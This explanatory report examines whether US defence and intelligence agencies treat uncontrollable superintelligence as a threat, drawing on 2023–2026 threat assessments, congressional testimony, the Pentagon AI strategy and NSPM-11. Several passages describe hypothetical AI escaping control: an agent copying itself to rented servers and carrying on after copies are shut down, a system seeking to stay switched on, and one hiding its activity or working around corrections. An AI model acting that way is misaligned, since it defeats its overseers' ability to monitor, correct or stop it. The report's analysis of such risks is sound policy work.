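# Will military and national security agencies come to treat uncontrollable superintelligence as a threat rather than a tool?

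## What would count as treating superintelligence as a threat?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability in nearly every domain. Military and national security agencies already have to consider whether to class it as a tool or a threat, because they are adopting advanced AI quickly and some of their own leaders warn that it may escape human control. An agency that regards AI as a tool works out how to get more from it than its rivals do. If it came to regard uncontrolled AI as a threat, it would gather intelligence on the danger, plan for it and perhaps decline to build certain systems. Outsiders can look for that change mainly in official documents, which have different authors and purposes.

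### Where governments write down their fears

In a threat assessment, intelligence agencies describe and rank the dangers they see. Analysts write it for presidents, ministers, legislators and commanders, who use it to decide where to send intelligence collectors, money and troops. The best-known public example is the US Annual Threat Assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress, but most others are secret. By convention, analysts describe the dangers and leave readers to decide what to do about them.

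Civil-emergency planners write risk registers for ministries, emergency services and local authorities. Britain's National Risk Register lists terrorism and cyberattacks alongside floods, pandemics and power failures, and planners score each one by likelihood and impact. Planners also include sources of serious harm that involve no hostile intention, such as pandemics, and call them hazards.

Ministry leaders use defence strategies to direct what their own forces and suppliers build. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out seven projects for that fiscal year in warfighting, intelligence and administration. One of them, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", which covers both American and enemy AI. Procurement rules operate at a lower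 level still and set what contracting officers may buy and what tests and guarantees they must demand. An official who requires a supplier to fix or withdraw a faulty model is treating AI as a product.

A strategy may omit uncontrolled AI because the topic belongs in a different document. Omission from a threat assessment is therefore stronger evidence that an agency does not see uncontrolled AI as a threat, though a classified version may discuss it.

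### Three dangers that share a vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across all domains, and superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that developers define superintelligence in several ways, typically as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Frontier models, which already exist, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

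Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. This could happen without superintelligence, for example if a fairly limited program spread faster than engineers could remove it. A superintelligence could also, in principle, outperform people in every field and still follow their instructions, though how realistic that is remains in dispute. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang also urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, a word that suggests a slower loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until they can no longer take them back.

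Official talk of "AI threats" can mean any of three things.

Adversary use means that a hostile state, group or person uses AI to do harm. The trade publication Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was using American-built AI for attack drones, hacking and disinformation.

Tool failure is harm from a system that makes errors or that people trust too much, but that they can still switch off or correct. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's highly automated system mistook the jet for an incoming missile. The Patriot was far simpler than today's AI, but this was a tool failure because the army could still stand the battery down and change its settings and procedures.

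The example of loss of control has to be imaginary. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software and the internet) copies itself from a laboratory's computers to rented servers in several countries. It keeps working towards a goal nobody chose, and when an operator shuts down one copy, others carry on.

The quickest way to tell the cases apart is to ask who could stop the system. If an adversary is using it, the adversary could, so an agency can respond with diplomacy, deterrence or retaliation. If a tool fails, its operator could stop it, and the remedy is better testing or training. In the hypothetical case of uncontrollable superintelligence, nobody could, and the remaining options are containment and disconnection. These cases can overlap. A hostile service might release an agent that it could not recall, and a bug that looks correctable may spread within days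 until it can't be corrected. Even so, an agency that groups all three cases under "AI risk" will tend to prepare for the one it knows best.

### Capability, intent and a machine with no capital city

Analysts commonly treat a threat as capability combined with intent. The American political scientist J. David Singer put the rule as a formula in 1958:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

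Because capability and intent are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but American analysts do not rank Britain as a nuclear threat because they see no hostile intent. A small militant group may have strong hostile intent and still rank low because it has little capability.

Intelligence services have built their methods around capability and intent. They estimate capability by counting missiles, factories and trained crews, and intent by studying speeches, doctrine, troop movements and intercepted conversations. The US National Security Act likewise defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism.

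The usual methods of judging an adversary's intent mostly don't work on an uncontrolled AI system. It has no officials whose conversations can be intercepted or who can be questioned. Its goals, if "goals" is the right word, come from training, and its developers cannot reliably identify them by examining the finished system. An analyst who requires evidence of hostile intent will therefore find no threat. Many AI safety researchers think this is the wrong test, because a system could cause serious harm without malice. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that a capable system pursuing almost any objective has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it achieve the objective. It could then harm people who were in its way, even if harming them was not its aim. Critics reply that real systems may never pursue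 goals as single-mindedly as this argument assumes.

Capability is also hard to assess. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a model's abilities may change when someone gives it new software tools or runs ten thousand copies. Deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose, which a superintelligence may not have. The system most likely to escape control may also be in a California data centre owned by an American company, where agencies that collect foreign intelligence have the least freedom to look.

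Agencies could set intent aside and treat uncontrolled AI as a hazard, as planners treat a pandemic. That would make it easier to classify, but a virus evolves around a vaccine without knowing the vaccination plan, while a superintelligence might model its opponents and adapt to them. Analysts call something that does this an adversary, yet a superintelligence might lack the politics that help them understand adversaries. Agencies could therefore list it as either a hazard or an adversary.

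Both outcomes would count as reclassification, meaning a change in an agency's practice from handling uncontrolled AI as a technical flaw in a tool to handling it as a danger in its own right. (Political scientists have a related term, securitisation, for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.)

Agencies could treat superintelligence as a threat and still use AI. The United States has fielded nuclear weapons since 1945 and has feared them for about as long. It fears other countries' arsenals, as well as accident, theft and unauthorised launch in its own. To guard against those internal risks, it puts coded locks on warheads and requires two people for sensitive tasks. The analogy is limited because a stored warhead, unlike an uncontrollable superintelligence, does nothing unless someone acts on it. But the nuclear case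 does show that one institution can treat a technology as both a tool and a threat for decades, with separate offices and budgets for each.

AI policy already has some of this double character. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that expanded federal oversight of advanced models but was also meant to foster innovation. Under the order, the government asked for a month of access to such models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order is evidence that the government can promote a technology and worry about it in the same document, but because it centred on cybersecurity, it is much weaker evidence of worry about losing control of AI.

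### Six signs, from cheap to costly

What an agency says about superintelligence can differ from how it uses AI, so what it gives up is more useful evidence. Six signs would indicate that an agency has come to treat superintelligence as a threat. Ordered by how much the agency gives up, from least to most, they are leaders' statements, a separate entry on a threat list, orders to collect intelligence on it, dedicated staff and money, emergency plans with authority to act, and limits on the state's own AI projects.

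Giving a speech takes little effort and binds almost nobody, at least in Washington, though in a one-party state a leader's words can carry more of the force of an instruction. A speech can show that a leader finds the idea of superintelligence as a threat respectable enough to voice in public, and it may give subordinates cover to work on it. On 4 December 2026, Giella reports, President Donald Trump said of AI, "Sometimes it might be too super", and advised a little care. The remark is weak evidence that he saw AI as a threat, because he was praising a new name for the technology at the time.

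A separate entry on a threat list takes more effort, because analysts from several agencies have to agree on the wording and readers have limited attention. It has to be separate because a sentence about unpredictable systems inside a passage on Chinese military AI would still present the danger as coming from China. Even a clear entry would prove only that analysts see the problem, since governments can list a danger for years and spend little on it.

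Tasking is the formal instruction to intelligence collectors about what to find out, and each new target takes time away from others. If policymakers asked their services to find out whether a foreign laboratory had lost control of a model, they would be treating loss of control as a real possibility that requires early warning. Outsiders seldom see such instructions and must infer them from hearings, job advertisements and leaks. The instructions are also easy to misread, because an order to watch Chinese laboratories may only mean that US officials want to know who is ahead.

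Staffing and budgets are evidence of a commitment that can outlast one worried official, and some of the figures are public. The relevant measures are how many people study containment, detection or recovery, and whether their funding continues into a second year. An office's title is a poor guide to its work. An "AI security" office may mostly protect models from foreign spies, which is useful but addresses adversaries' use of AI rather than AI that no one can control.

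An emergency plan is stronger evidence that a government treats superintelligence as a threat if it specifies who may order a data centre offline, on what evidence, under which law, and who answers to the owner afterwards. A government that settles those points has accepted a legal and political fight in advance. It may still think the event unlikely, since armed forces plan for many things they do not expect. A plan that names no one with power to act, or a general cyberattack plan with a line about AI added, is closer to a speech as evidence.

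Of the signs that an agency treats superintelligence as a threat, limiting the state's own AI projects requires the greatest sacrifice. The agency might refuse a system that works, cap the autonomy it allows, or pause development while a rival continues. Each of these gives up capability, which the agency values most, so fear is a plausible explanation. But the limit could also result from overspending, unreliable software, a lawsuit or a diplomatic bargain. The evidence is strongest when officials give loss of control as their reason and keep the limit after the system starts to perform well. The absence of a limit is weaker evidence that an agency sees no threat, because it may believe in the danger but fear falling behind more.

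### The year the US government renamed AI

These signs are now harder to identify in American documents because the US government's official name for AI in general has been "Super intelligence" since September 2026.

Trump announced the idea at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. The poll drew more than 50,000 votes, 65% of them for "super", and the order that followed cites no other consultation. Trump issued the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Six technology executives signed it alongside him,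 including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Agencies must now write "Super intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms wherever the rule applies. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archival records keep their wording, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a cable in October extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles at the State Department. Trump has said that people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy".

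The order keeps the existing legal meaning, defining "Super intelligence" as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Trump's order of January 2025 on American AI dominance, in the Federal Register (2025), relies on the same paragraph of the US Code. The definition covers a spam filter, but a system pursuing objectives that no human set, the case that worries people about superintelligence, fits it awkwardly. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose statutory language to Congress, including on whether the new term should replace the old one in law.

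On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission is to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office is meant to enable an "SI-First" military. It supports the same programs as before, including the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and existing contracts continue. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone and changes no regulation. The office's website did change, and now lists two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs Maven, and a former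 military official warned that such secrecy raises the risk of misuse.

The label "super intelligence" has drawn several objections. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One within hours of the United Nations speech, explained that the phrase already had a meaning. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some specialists call the label more aspirational than accurate. The writer David Litt objects in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that public language already dwells too much on the intelligence of these systems and too little on the artifice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence.

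If Lieu is right, "SI" will mean one thing in a Pentagon release and another in a congressional hearing. The term is already easy to misread. The banner on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page reads "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Under the order this means a race in AI, but a foreign analyst estimating American intent could take it as an announced race to build machines beyond human ability. The page also applies the label to older policies, calling an export programme from July 2025 "The American SI Stack", although the programme dates from fourteen months before the term existed. The Trump administration has also created a Super Intelligence Task Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Giella reports that its recent output is guidance on AI compliance, though its name alone might suggest two of the six signs, intelligence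 tasking and staff.

The executive branch's definition also makes it harder for officials to warn clearly about superintelligence proper, because a warning about "uncontrolled SI" could now refer to a faulty chatbot. Under the same definition, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders calls for would cover spam filters.

Spelling is little help in telling the two uses apart. The industry usually writes one word and the order two capitalised ones, but the White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* page also uses the phrase in lower case, and it still has a link to "AI Education". A safer check is to put "AI" back into the sentence. If the sentence still makes sense, as Stanley's does, the text is about the technology in general, and it counts as evidence about superintelligence or loss of control only if it describes what the system can do or people being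 unable to stop it.

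## What do US threat assessments say about AI beyond human control?

In the March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, US intelligence agencies called for humans to keep control of AI, but they did not explain how people might lose control or how likely that was. The law requires the agencies to produce an assessment each year. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, prepares it with the other agencies, so the wording is closer to a negotiated agreement than to one analyst's opinion. All four assessments from 2023 to 2026 came out before the US government renamed AI, so the term has its ordinary meaning in them.

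### Where AI appeared before 2026

In the foreword to the 2023 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) did not mention AI by name. It wrote that fast-changing technologies could disrupt business and society, for better or worse, and create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. In the chapter on China, analysts called the country the top threat to American technological competitiveness. A section on developments in technology appeared under "Additional Transnational Issues", beside migration and organised crime. Climate change and health security had their own chapters, so the format could accommodate a danger that no enemy intended.

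AI was more prominent a year later. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) opened a section called "Disruptive Technology" with AI and biotechnology, and wrote that both were spreading so fast that it was hard for companies and governments to shape norms. Analysts also warned of AI's "unintended consequences", such as deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. These are unintended only from the developer's point of view, since they are mostly things that people do with AI rather than cases of systems escaping their makers.

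That section described China as pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons, and Russia as making deepfakes and learning to fool experts with them. It did not mention AI acting outside human control, although the same edition covered extreme weather and the risk of another pandemic.

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then changed the format. It grouped threats "by actor or perpetrator", with one chapter on criminals and terrorists and another on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI was no longer covered in a general technology section but as part of what rivals were doing. ODNI judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its army probably planned to use large language models, the kind of AI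 behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate people. Pro-China accounts had already used AI-generated newsreaders to stir up American arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

Even the COVID-19 pandemic went into the chapter on China, which discussed Beijing's secrecy and the possibility of a laboratory origin. An AI system that had escaped everyone's control would have been hard to place in this edition. Analysts could have put it under the country where it was built, but not if that country was the United States.

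### Two sentences in March 2026

ODNI released its next threat assessment on 18 March 2026. According to *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), it has three parts, covering the homeland, technological challenges (AI and quantum computing) and a range of other threats. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the last three editions and found that AI is far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025, but more as something that shapes other threats than as a threat itself.

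The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted about a page of its threat assessment to AI. After defining AI and noting the worldwide interest in systems that generate text, images and video, it said it was essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". The next paragraph covers the advantage the United States gains from leading in AI, and most of the rest covers advanced chips and China's plan to take the lead by 2030.

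The agencies also wrote that AI has influenced targeting in recent wars, could help to design weapons and make uncrewed vehicles more independent, and helps intelligence analysts to make sense of very large datasets. They said these applications need "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. American forces and intelligence agencies use AI for some of the same jobs, so the agencies were partly warning about their own tools, in a document that is otherwise mostly about foreign governments, terrorists and criminals.

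The sentence on keeping control is odd for intelligence analysis because it gives a remedy without stating the danger. It also lacks the language of likelihood that the analysts used elsewhere, as when they wrote that hostile hackers "almost certainly" will continue their operations and that China "probably" will keep trying to bring about unification with Taiwan without a war. They gave no probability, date, type of system or description of the harm for a loss of human control of AI, so they made no prediction that anyone could later check.

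The analysts could have written more about uncontrolled AI. On the following page, they discussed a quantum computer able to break today's encryption, although no country has built one. They explained which information it would expose (financial, medical and governmental) and what kind of encryption might resist it. They also said the timetable was unclear and listed the technical obstacles. A similar paragraph on uncontrolled AI might have described a system that copies itself to computers its owner cannot reach, and the signs that it was about to do so. The comparison is limited, because the encryption threat still involves someone who wants to read the messages, and that fits an intelligence agency's habits better than a machine that no one is directing.

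Analysts also considered accidents. In the passage on chemical and biological weapons, they noted that advances in biotechnology could raise the potential for the unintentional release of pathogens. They gave this only part of a sentence, but identified both what would escape and the kind of work it would escape from.

The assessment's short time frame only partly explains its treatment of superintelligence. Analysts focus on threats "primarily during the next year", and many of them may have thought superintelligence was further away than that. But the introduction also allows for cases in which early attention could prevent something worse, and the analysts did make a longer-term forecast about missiles. They expected the number able to threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

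### Which danger did Gabbard mean?

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went further than the written assessment when she presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In the prepared testimony from ODNI (2026), she called it critical for humans to remain in control of how people use AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

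Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, used almost identical words the next day before the House intelligence committee, so the wording was deliberate. She told members that she was presenting the agencies' assessments, not her own views. But the phrase about machines violating American interests is weaker evidence of what the agencies had agreed, because it is not in the written document they prepared together.

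The part about how people use AI fits adversary use, and Gabbard had given an example of people directing an AI tool earlier in the same testimony. In August 2025, she said, hackers used one to steal data from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions and to demand money. Defense One described the operation as run by China, but Gabbard blamed no country in her prepared Senate text or her House statement, referring only to "cyber actors" in both.

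The part about machines is harder to classify. Gabbard may have been thinking of autonomous weapons. American officers commonly use "domain" for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and her next remarks on AI were about China, weapons design and targeting, and warned of threats that could appear "on the battlefield". An enemy drone that chooses its own targets would violate American interests autonomously, but its commander could still recall it, so this would be adversary use. If an American drone did the same thing because of a software fault, it would be a tool failure, as long as its crew could shut it down.

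She may instead have meant loss of control, and her wording fits that reading better. Her sentence describes machines committing the violation, mentions no foreign government directing them, and presents the danger as humans failing to "remain in control". "All domains" could also mean every area of life, since the written assessment refers to AI's effect on "all industries and domains". But she did not suggest that people might be unable to regain control, which is the difference between loss of control and a fault that an engineer can fix.

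The best reading is that Gabbard described a category broad enough to include loss of control, which the 2024 technology section did not contain. Her description doesn't show that the agencies expected loss of control or had studied it, and neither she nor the written assessment mentioned superintelligence. The written warning about the "risk of AI autonomy" more clearly treats the problem as tool failure, since it concerns particular applications and recommends better engineering before deployment.

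In the House hearing, Gabbard added "the IC assesses" (IC means intelligence community) to many judgements that had lacked it in the Senate text, including the one about China's ambition to lead in AI. She did not add it to the sentence about human control. This may be chance, because other sentences also went without it, but it is consistent with the sentence being a statement of principle rather than the product of analysis. She also said in the House that large-scale AI adoption posed "serious risks", where the Senate text had only "risks".

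### Did the agencies call AI the top threat?

Some news outlets interpreted the assessment much more strongly. Defense One reported in its headline that the agencies had elevated AI to "a top global threat". The Defense Post reported that AI ranked first, under the headline *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*.

The agencies' chapter on the homeland opens with a list of their "top concerns" there for the coming year, which does not include AI. The list covers organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026) draws a similar list from the same document, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main strategic challenge and crime, drugs, migration and terrorism as the immediate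 threats.

The headline writers may have relied on the order of the chapters, since technology comes before military, space and cyber threats. In 2023 and 2024 the agencies warned that the order of threats did not necessarily reflect their importance. The 2026 edition has no such warning, and Gabbard told senators that its structure followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, "starting with threats to our Homeland". Even if the order reflects priority, the headline is wrong because technology comes second. More accurately, AI gained its own heading, and analysts connected it with several other threats.

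The error can make the agencies look more worried about AI itself than they were. The Defense Post summarised the warning as one about adversaries "weaponizing" AI. Even if the agencies had ranked that warning first, they would have been ranking adversaries' use of AI rather than loss of control, which gets a sentence or two on page 12.

### The strategies and the Defense Intelligence Agency

The omission of uncontrolled AI from a strategy is weaker evidence than its omission from a threat assessment. The White House's National Security Strategy of November 2025 named AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which it wanted American technology and standards to lead the world. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 set four priorities for the armed forces, none of which was uncontrolled AI: defending the homeland, deterring China, having allies carry more of the burden and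 rebuilding the defence industry.

An article in The National Interest (2026) judged the Annual Threat Assessment sharper and strategically sounder than the intelligence analysis in either strategy. It praised the focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and approved of the attention to AI, which it discussed under the heading "Cyber and Technology Competition". It criticized the assessment for hedging on enemy hacking, Taiwan and Europe. On this view, a better assessment would be more specific about what hostile states are doing, but it would not necessarily give more attention to a danger with no state behind it.

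The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, so its analysts are most likely to encounter AI as part of another country's arsenal. Its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, appeared beside Gabbard at the Senate hearing. The National Intelligence Council worked with every agency on the document, so the DIA had a part in the sentence about humans keeping control. That is weak evidence of what the DIA itself thinks about uncontrolled AI, because the text was a joint one and the sentence is so general that few officials would object to it.

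### What a public document leaves out

The agencies may have written far more about loss of control in secret. *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, an opinion article in the trade publication OODA Loop, defends the public edition against the charge of vagueness. It argues that the edition is meant to raise awareness, and that analysts base their judgements on large volumes of classified material whose details they cannot share widely. A secret assessment of uncontrolled AI might rest on an intercepted conversation about an accident in a foreign laboratory, or on an American company's confidential test results, neither of which could appear in a public document.

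Secrecy would better explain why the assessments omit details about loss of control than why they omit the subject. In the 2026 edition, the agencies disclosed that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon without revealing how they knew, though much of their information presumably came from sensitive sources. They could also have mentioned loss of control without revealing their sources.

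The foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", but the same offer appears in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, so it does not hint at a secret chapter on AI. The public text shows what the agencies were willing to defend in front of Congress, allies and enemies, and gives some idea of how much attention they thought a subject deserved. It cannot settle whether a classified paper on AI beyond human control exists, what probability such a paper gives, or whether any of the analysts behind it disagreed.

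Agencies can also leave out a subject because their legal remit is mainly foreign. In 2025 they introduced their assessment as an account of what "foreign actors" were doing to the United States. If an American company lost control of its model, the emergency would be domestic, at least at first, and other parts of government might be better placed to warn about it.

Politics is another possible reason. At the hearing on the 2024 assessment, intelligence chiefs discussed AI and disinformation at length. Defense One found almost nothing about it in the 2026 document or the Senate hearing, although European officials were still raising it that week. In between, the Trump administration and its party had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. Climate change also had its own section in 2024 but later lost it. Threat assessments can evidently drop a subject when an administration's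 priorities change, even if the danger has not shrunk. A future administration could likewise add loss of control to the list without new evidence about AI, or remove the sentence that is there now.

The foreword to the 2026 edition gives a clue to those priorities. It advised caution about "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". An analyst who wanted to add a hypothetical, leaderless and possibly American-made danger would have had to argue against that advice.

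### What members of Congress could ask

Officials' answers to questions from members of Congress could be better evidence than their prepared statements, because officials have less control over the subject. In Defense One's account of the 2024 hearing, all the remarks on AI were about how adversaries might use it or were using it. Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections. William Burns, then the CIA director, described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers, and Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, spoke of Russian influence operations in Ukraine.

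Defense One's account of the Senate hearing of 18 March 2026 includes no exchange about losing control of AI, though a short news story covers only a fraction of such a hearing. Gabbard's statement gave senators reason to raise the subject. They could usefully have asked which machines she meant, whether their owners would be able to stop them, whether the agencies have ever estimated the likelihood of loss of control, and which agency would be responsible for noticing if it happened in a foreign laboratory. An intelligence chief might reply that such matters belong in a closed session, but even that would be informative if it confirmed that an estimate existed.

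### The assessments and the six signs

The clearest of the six signs of reclassification in these documents is a statement by a leader, which is also the easiest sign to produce. Gabbard, then head of the intelligence community, told both intelligence committees in public that machines might act against Americans autonomously. Her position gives the remark some weight, but the remark did not commit any agency to act.

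The 2026 threat assessment gives AI its own heading, which the 2025 edition did not, but it has no separate heading for loss of control. That risk appears on the same page as chips, Chinese ambitions and the benefits of American leadership. An entry that met the standard would describe uncontrolled AI as a source of harm and give some idea of its likelihood, as analysts already do for hackers and missiles.

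The documents contain no sign that intelligence agencies have been assigned to work on loss of control. The agencies wrote in the introduction that all the threats in the assessment "require a robust intelligence response", but the same phrase appears in earlier editions and covers threats as different as fentanyl and satellites. A separate presidential directive, NSPM-11, orders the collection of intelligence on foreign AI.

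Staff, budgets, emergency plans and limits on the government's own AI projects would normally be in other documents, so their absence here is weak evidence. The agencies came close to discussing such limits when they wrote that people should reduce the risks of autonomy before broad deployment. Requiring the Pentagon to prove it had reduced those risks before fielding a system would be a real limit, but the agencies have no power to impose that requirement.

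## Why do US defence directives still treat advanced AI as a tool?

The president and the defence secretary do have that power, and each issued a directive on military AI in 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January. Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which binds the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, on 5 June. Both men wanted AI used more widely and sooner, and neither wrote about a system that nobody could control. Trump also ordered agencies to keep their AI controllable, but mainly to guard against interference by suppliers and foreign governments.

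### "Speed wins"

Hegseth issued the strategy alongside two memoranda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the three documents as an agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Researchers use "alignment" for the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers want. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling his staff to accept the risk of fielding systems that might sometimes pursue the wrong thing. But he did not define the word, and elsewhere in the six-page memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant offices and plans that do not yet match. The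 technical meaning fits a memo about AI models better, but one undefined word is weak evidence that the Pentagon has thought about misaligned AI and decided to accept the risk.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to measure how quickly his seven showcase projects deploy AI and to report the figures every month. He also asked for figures on how much people use the systems and what difference they make to missions. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by adoption instead of reliability or performance, which is a little unfair given the request for mission figures. But he did not ask for a count of how often a system did something its operators had not intended.

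Other instructions leave less time to notice such behaviour. The Department of War must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification, along with slow hiring and contracting, among the "blockers" that officials should remove. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

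Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy did not discuss ethics. Hegseth did include a paragraph on "Responsible AI", but he used it to rule out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses.

He has since begun to reorganise part of the armed forces along the same lines. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a means of getting drones and robots to the whole force quickly. A four-star officer will lead it from October 2027. Its approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The mission does not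 include keeping control of those capabilities. This omission is unremarkable, since an artillery command's mission statement would probably not discuss misfires either, but it is how officials write about equipment.

### Control in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out Trump's policy under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make frontier models available to their staff "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial and open-source systems where they can, and may build their own where security or the mission rules that out. Under accountability, the memorandum forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

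The directive treats control as part of assurance. Agencies must ensure that every AI system they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Taken literally, this broad duty would require an agency to reject a system it could not control. In the next sentence, though, Trump made clear that he had companies and adversaries in mind. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

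A supplier who can switch off a targeting system in mid-battle is plainly a danger to a commander. But the same switch might be useful if people were losing control of the system, because the developer knows the model best and may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Trump did not require anyone to have such a switch. He may have allowed one that the government has approved, although the proviso about approval can also be read as applying only to modifications.

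If Trump had meant to include loss of control, he would probably have done so in the definitions. He defined controllability as people being able to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to correct it when necessary. This assumes that monitoring will reveal what matters and that corrections will work. A system that hid its activity or worked around each correction would not meet the definition, but officials might not find out until they needed to intervene. He defined steerability as being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is closer to what researchers call alignment, because it concerns what happens inside the model, which developers still cannot check reliably.

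Trump's memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, and recovering from, degraded performance or lost data, whether caused by a malfunction or an attack. A model that competently did something nobody had asked for would fit this definition poorly. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, so the drafters may have needed it for the classified annex.

The research clause is the closest NSPM-11 comes to a programme against loss of control. Agencies "shall prioritize" research into technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and progress on steerability could help with a superintelligence as well as with today's models. But Trump specified no lead agency, funding or deadline for this research, while the clauses immediately before and after it set 120-day deadlines.

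Trump was more specific about foreign AI. The Director of National Intelligence must "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", as well as foreign uses and policies, that threaten American security or competitiveness. The wording matters because tasking commits resources, which makes it one of the stronger signs that an agency sees a threat. An intelligence officer could stretch the clause to cover a Chinese laboratory that was losing control of a model, but it more naturally covers one that was doing well, and it can't cover an American laboratory. In a related clause, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and other agencies to help American companies protect their models, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model.

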